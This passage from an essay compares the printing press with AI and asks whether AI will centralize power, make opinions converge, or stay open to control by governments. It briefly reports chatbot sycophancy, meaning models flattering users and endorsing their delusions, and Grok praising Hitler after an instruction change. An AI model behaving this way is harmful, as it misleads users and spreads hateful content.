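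They did not measure printing, so they cannot say how much of this the press caused. Rulers had wanted Church land long before Luther, and some took it without leaving the Church. Charles V, a defender of the Church, seized the domain of the Bishop of Utrecht, for example. But if Rubin is right that presses helped cities turn Protestant, printing also helped create the conditions that let princes make a better bargain.

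Princes also gained control over religion. The Peace of Augsburg in 1555 established the principle that a territory's ruler chose its faith. Leipzig had printed more editions in the 1490s than any other German-speaking city, but it remained Catholic until 1539, when its Catholic duke died and his Protestant brother succeeded him. Konstanz had converted through its own council, but after the Protestants lost the war of 1546–47, it lost its independence and the Habsburgs made it Catholic again.

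Whether this counts as decentralization depends on whose position one considers. Across Europe, authority over belief and the power to make rules passed from one pope to many rulers and churches. In Hesse, a farmer who had dealt with both an abbot and a prince now dealt mainly with the prince. He might hear doctrines that Rome condemned, but he had no more say than before in how he was governed.

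### Networks and hierarchies

Reviewers of *The Square and the Tower* often object that networks and hierarchies are not really opposites. An army or a church is also a set of people with ties to one another, and Ferguson himself says in the book that a hierarchy is a special kind of network. Reviewers also complain that he applies the contrast to so many episodes that it explains too little about each one.

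Luther's letters support the first complaint. About 44 percent of the letters he is known to have sent by 1522 went to George Spalatin, secretary and adviser to the Elector of Saxony. Spalatin persuaded the elector to protect Luther and let him reshape the university at Wittenberg. Without a prince's protection, the most important network of the early Reformation might have lost Luther, its central figure.

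Ferguson's claim that hierarchies recovered only in the 1790s is also hard to reconcile with the fact that German princes were collecting monastery revenues in the 1530s and choosing their subjects' religion by 1555. Hierarchies also fought in the first of Germany's religious wars, where the Protestant side was a league of princes and cities. Cantoni and colleagues note that the league's official position paper of 1540 dealt with property rights first and religious doctrine second. Ferguson could correctly reply that no single hierarchy replaced Rome across Europe, but many smaller ones replaced it within their own borders.

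Ferguson's contrast works much better for the 1520s. Before 1530, princes played only a small part in pushing cities to reform, and the movement had no central organization. The Church had crushed or contained earlier reformers such as Jan Hus, whose followers had no presses. In 1521 Charles V outlawed Luther and offered a reward for his capture, which largely ended his travels. By then Luther's books were in print across the empire, and his students were carrying his ideas to towns he had never visited.

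## Comparing AI with the printing press

Many people who expect AI to disperse power reason from cases like Luther's:

1. Printing made texts cheap to copy.
2. Cheap copying dispersed power.
3. AI makes intelligence cheap.
4. Therefore AI will disperse power.

Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, gave an early version of the argument in *Gutenberg's message to the AI era* (Brookings, 2024). He wrote that cheap printing "democratized and stimulated human inquiry" and that both the press and AI redistribute power. He called Gutenberg's press an open-source technology because other people could copy and improve the design, and he cited an estimate of more than 8,000 open-source generative AI models on the code-sharing site GitHub. He overstates how widely the press spread, saying that every major European city had one within fifty years, when 40 of the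 100 largest had none. The number of models is also weak evidence, since it doesn't measure how many people could build a good one from scratch.

The political economist Andy Hall accepts the comparison between AI and the printing press only "to a point." In *Building Political Superintelligence* (2026), he starts from the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet, who traced modern democracy to cheap printed books. Hall thinks AI could do more than books did, because it can find information for people and help them understand it. He imagines everyone having an AI delegate that follows school board meetings and tracks what elected representatives do.

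But Hall finds AI far more centralized than printing. Printers in many places could, at least in theory, print what they liked, whereas a few companies own the most capable AI models and can change them remotely. Hall doubts that you could count on your AI delegate to file a complaint against the company that built it if the company instructed it not to. The companies have published principles for how their models should behave, but each company interprets its own principles and can rewrite them whenever it likes.

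An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute mocks Hall for expecting Condorcet's age of reason without the guillotine. This is a little unfair, because Hall points out that Condorcet wrote while hiding from the Terror and that tools for spreading knowledge can serve tyrants.

Hall's worry about ownership reveals a gap in the second premise. Cheap copying may have dispersed power only because many independent printers were doing it, as the evidence on competition between German printers suggests. If so, a few companies selling cheap intelligence could spread access widely without dispersing power.

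### Few producers and similar answers

Other writers expect AI to bring people's opinions closer together. The journalist Dylan Matthews, in *Pro-social media* (2026), calls a medium *converging* if it brings its users' pictures of the world closer and *diverging* if it pushes them apart. His classic example of a diverging medium is printing because, as Eisenstein argued, readers could compare books and see that the books disagreed. Network television was a converging medium. In the mid-1960s, 90 percent of American televisions in use at the dinner hour were tuned to one of three newscasts, all of which relied heavily on official sources. Matthews acknowledges that this had drawbacks. In 1961 CBS fired a reporter, Howard K. Smith, for "editorializing" in favor of civil rights activists.

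Matthews thinks chatbots resemble television, because a model behaves much the same for everyone until a user gives it some context. One of his examples is Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI built into the social network X. After an immigration agent shot a woman in Minneapolis, users asked Grok whether she had been trying to run him over. Grok answered that she had not, which displeased many of the conservatives who had asked. Other companies' models gave similar answers.

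Jerusalem Demsas makes a similar prediction in The Argument's *Are you there Grok?* (May 2026). She argues that few companies can afford to build frontier models, and that these companies train on overlapping data and hire from the same few thousand researchers, who move between them. But unlike Matthews, she stresses that print helped London English displace other varieties and gave states the paperwork they needed to govern. Matthews thinks AI reverses what printing did, while Demsas thinks AI continues part of it. Since they reach the same conclusion from opposite accounts of printing, their case must rest on what we know about chatbots.

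The philosopher Dan Williams argues that social media moved influence from experts to the public and that language models "shift influence back towards expert opinion" (quoted in Roper, 2026, *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*). According to the Ukrainian outlet Hvylya, Williams compares chatbots to the "intelligence bureaus" that Walter Lippmann proposed a century ago, in which experts would assemble facts for citizens and officials. If Williams is right, AI would partly reverse the decentralization of authority that Eisenstein credited to print.

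Some evidence suggests that people now consult fewer sources. Demsas cites a Pew Research Center study from March 2025, in which people using Google were half as likely to click on a link when an AI summary appeared. In a study from early 2026, the summaries cut clicks to other sites by 38 percent and raised the share of searches that ended without a click from 54 to 72 percent. However, these figures don't measure whether people believe the answers they read.

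There is less evidence that different models give similar answers. Kelsey Piper, a colleague of Demsas, asked versions of ChatGPT, Claude and the Chinese model DeepSeek the same 15 questions, and found that all three tended to express liberal values, whatever language she used. The evidence from Grok is mixed. In 2025 xAI instructed it not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims, and within days it praised Hitler. The company withdrew many of the changes. Demsas concludes that it is hard to make a model depart from the text it was trained on, but she also cites a New York Times analysis that found Grok had moved right on government and the economy. xAI's changes also showed how quickly one company could alter what all its users were reading.

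### Burn-Murdoch's simulation

John Burn-Murdoch of the Financial Times tried to estimate how chatbots affect opinion and concluded that they nudge people toward moderate, expert-aligned views. The organizational scientist James Rosen-Birch describes and attacks his method in UnHerd (2026). Burn-Murdoch used language models to simulate users, gave half of them beliefs based on survey data, and had them all discuss politics with the main chatbots. He then calculated each simulated user's new opinion as a weighted average of their original view (80 percent) and the chatbot's response (20 percent).

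If that description is right, the method itself makes convergence very likely. Suppose two users stand at −8 and 8 on a scale of political opinion, and a chatbot gives both of them an answer at −1. Their new positions are 0.8 × (−8) + 0.2 × (−1) = −6.6 and 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × (−1) = 6.2. The gap between them shrinks by 20 percent, as it would for any answer given to both. If the chatbot instead flatters them, answering −4 to the first and 4 to the second, the gap still shrinks by 10 percent. It can grow only if the chatbot's answers are further apart than the users were. The simulation can therefore measure how much chatbots adjust their answers to the user, but it can't show that real people would move toward those answers.

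Rosen-Birch also objects to the 20 percent figure. Burn-Murdoch cited as support a study in *Science* that measured how far chatbots could move people's opinions, but the researchers had set the models to persuade. People who ask an ordinary chatbot about politics may change their opinions much less.

Matthews's other objection, and his biggest doubt, is sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter users and endorse what they already believe. He worries about it because a chatbot that supports one person's delusions gives that person a very different picture of the world from everyone else's. He suspects that it affects a minority of users, after long conversations, and that the threat of lawsuits will push companies to reduce it. Brady and Finkel, in *Social media polarized us. AI is about to make it worse*, are more pessimistic. Both have studied polarization for years and say they would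 like the hopeful view to be true.

Users can also make their chatbots diverge on purpose. Demsas concedes that anyone can ask a chatbot for the best argument for any position, true or false. She replies that the companies still control production, just as printing had gatekeepers and still produced many conflicting books. Her reply is a good defense of the claim that AI centralizes production, but it concedes much of the claim that AI brings beliefs together. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) leave open whether AI will bring beliefs together in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*. They expect models to work best on what is common in their training data, which favors sameness, but they think people could build groups of models that represent different perspectives and debate one another.

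### Who builds the models

Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, estimates that about five companies are racing to build the most capable models, though he says there could be as few as two or as many as a dozen. At the end of 2026, the strongest public models came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. By contrast, fifty years after Gutenberg, 205 European cities had received a press.

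Cost explains much of why AI development is more concentrated than printing was. A set of type cost several years of a craftsman's wages, but a single merchant could pay for it. For AI, Ferguson cites forecasts that Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle will invest between $4 trillion and $9 trillion over five years, and he notes that nearly all the most advanced chips come from Taiwan. Even rich countries have trouble competing. He describes France's Mistral as really Europe's only AI company, and its best model ranked 114th on the leaderboard he consulted.

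Open-weight models are the main counterweight to centralization in AI. According to Ferguson, Anthropic estimated that open-source models and foreign developers would match its Mythos model within six to eighteen months. This forecast covers only one model and comes from a company that wants Washington to protect an American lead of 12 to 24 months. Still, the best open-weight models, which are Chinese, do seem to trail by months rather than years. Demsas notes that people can now run older models on a single workstation. Training a new model takes far more computing power. Open weights therefore spread the use of AI much more than the ability to build it, and users still depend on a few developers to keep publishing new models.

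### Withdrawing a pamphlet or a model

The differences in control are easiest to see in a case where someone with authority wants a text or a model gone.

| | Printed pamphlet | Hosted model | Downloaded open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Stop it** | Officials have to find and stop each printer | The owner can shut it off, or a government can order the owner to | The developer can stop offering downloads, but existing copies still run |
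| **Alter it** | A printer can change the next edition, but not the copies already sold | The owner can change it for every user at once | Each user can change their own copy |
| **Recall it** | Officials have to search for copies one by one | The owner can withdraw it within hours | Nobody can reliably do so |

In 1515 Pope Leo X forbade the publication of any book without the Church's approval. Wheeler treats this as an early attempt to regulate a technology's effects once the technology had spread too far. Luther's pamphlets spread anyway. The pope could announce a rule for all of Christendom, but he needed a cooperative ruler or magistrate in every town to enforce it.

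The US government had a much easier job restricting access to AI models in June 2026. On June 12, it ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) explains that the Commerce Department was treating access to the models as an export that required a license. Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, complained that the government was recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people.

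According to Anthropic, officials worried that a way around the model's safeguards could help people find software flaws. The company replied that the flaws in the demonstration were minor and that rival models could find them too. The models were unavailable for nineteen days. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) records that access returned on July 1.

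Nobody could have withdrawn a popular pamphlet worldwide in an evening and then restored it. Even the Stationers' Company could not take back every book that people had already bought. Anthropic's customers, however, could still use its older models or switch to a competitor. Having several producers limited the damage, although American companies are all subject to the same government.

The order's legal basis was shaky. An essay from the Harvard Law Review doubts that the export rules apply to access to a hosted model, and notes that in May 2025 the Commerce Department had rescinded the rule that would have created a control category for model weights. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that officials wanted to block the model for everybody and used export law because it was available, and that this in practice created a licensing system. The administration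 later drew up a "voluntary framework" for frontier models, which Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls voluntary in name only. As of October, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026), the government had not published the framework, and outsiders did not know which models it covered.

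If Anthropic had published the weights of Fable 5, the same order could have stopped it from distributing more copies, but anyone who already had one could have kept using it. Khawam therefore thinks export controls on open-weight models have to work at other chokepoints. American law may also make these models harder to control. In *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, Thorlin (2026) argues that recent rulings leave the federal government little room to regulate them. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech.

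A downloaded model gives its user more freedom than a pamphlet in some ways, since the user can modify it as well as keep it. But running a large model requires expensive chips, while reading a pamphlet requires no special equipment.

### Is printing the right comparison?

The art historian Sonja Drimmer (2025), in *The Printing Press Democratized Knowledge*, complains that critics of AI dispute what it will achieve but accept the claim that printing democratized knowledge. She argues that the press could do nothing without paper, roads and people who could already read, and that nobody would have invested in printing books without a market for them. She also thinks "democratized" is the wrong word for selling more copies of something at a lower price, and points out that much of what printers sold was nonsense. She is right about the slogan, because nothing in the evidence from German cities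 shows that presses gave ordinary people more say in government. But that evidence suggests that printing helped some cities break with Rome, so her criticism leaves room for the narrower claim that printing decentralized authority over belief.

The historian Ada Palmer thinks the printing press should be compared with the computer rather than with AI alone. In the interview *Six Gutenberg Revolutions in a Row* (Liu, Palmer and Erkers, 2026), she says people in Silicon Valley keep asking whether they have had six Gutenberg revolutions ten years apart, when they have had one, the computer. Social media and generative AI are later stages of it, as pamphlets and newspapers were later stages of printing. If she is right, social media, which let almost anyone publish, and chatbots, which only a few companies can build, belong to a single revolution that has both decentralized and centralized power,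 and its latest stage is not a reliable guide to where it will end up. Palmer also dislikes stories in which great forces make the outcome inevitable, because they leave out people's choices. The novelist Ken Liu, who joined her in the interview, suspects people like these stories because someone who is merely an agent of history does not have to justify what he is doing.

*AI is (not) the new* (Qadri, Prabhakaran and Denton, 2026) tries to make such comparisons more precise by separating structural effects, which follow from how a technology works, from contingent ones, which depend on institutions and choices. It argues that the break-up of the Catholic Church was a contingent effect of printing, because it also required translations of the Bible and princes who would protect the reformers. That fits what happened to Luther. But the paper's example of a structural effect, that the press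 could produce thousands of "perfectly identical" texts, is the strong version of fixity that Johns refuted.

Qadri and colleagues' main example of a structural effect of AI is the loss of sources. An index sends a reader to a page by a known author, but a language model blends patterns from a vast number of texts before it produces an answer. The reader cannot trace the answer back or see where the texts disagreed, and adding citations afterwards only partly solves the problem. Qadri and colleagues admit that others might disagree about which effects are structural, since companies could, for instance, publish their training data or spend more on understanding how their models work.

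The same test applies to the events of June 2026. The government could make Fable 5 unavailable because Anthropic hosted it, and hosting is a choice, since a developer can publish a model's weights instead. The cost of training is harder to classify. It comes partly from the technology, but a government or a group of universities could pay for it, and cheaper methods could reduce it.

Ferguson gave printing a large role in *The Square and the Tower* but does not mention it in his 2026 paper on AI. He compares the rivalry between the United States and China to the nuclear arms race, and the rivalry between AI companies to the Mafia families who fought over the narcotics trade. These comparisons lead him to treat wide access as the danger. He wants the companies to stop releasing more and more advanced models to the public, and he wants the two governments to keep models as capable as Mythos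 from spreading, much as treaties have tried to do with nuclear weapons. He also wrote that a government regulator could no more restrain the AI companies than the FBI could restrain the Mafia in the 1950s. He dated the paper June 2, ten days before the Commerce Department sent its order to Anthropic.
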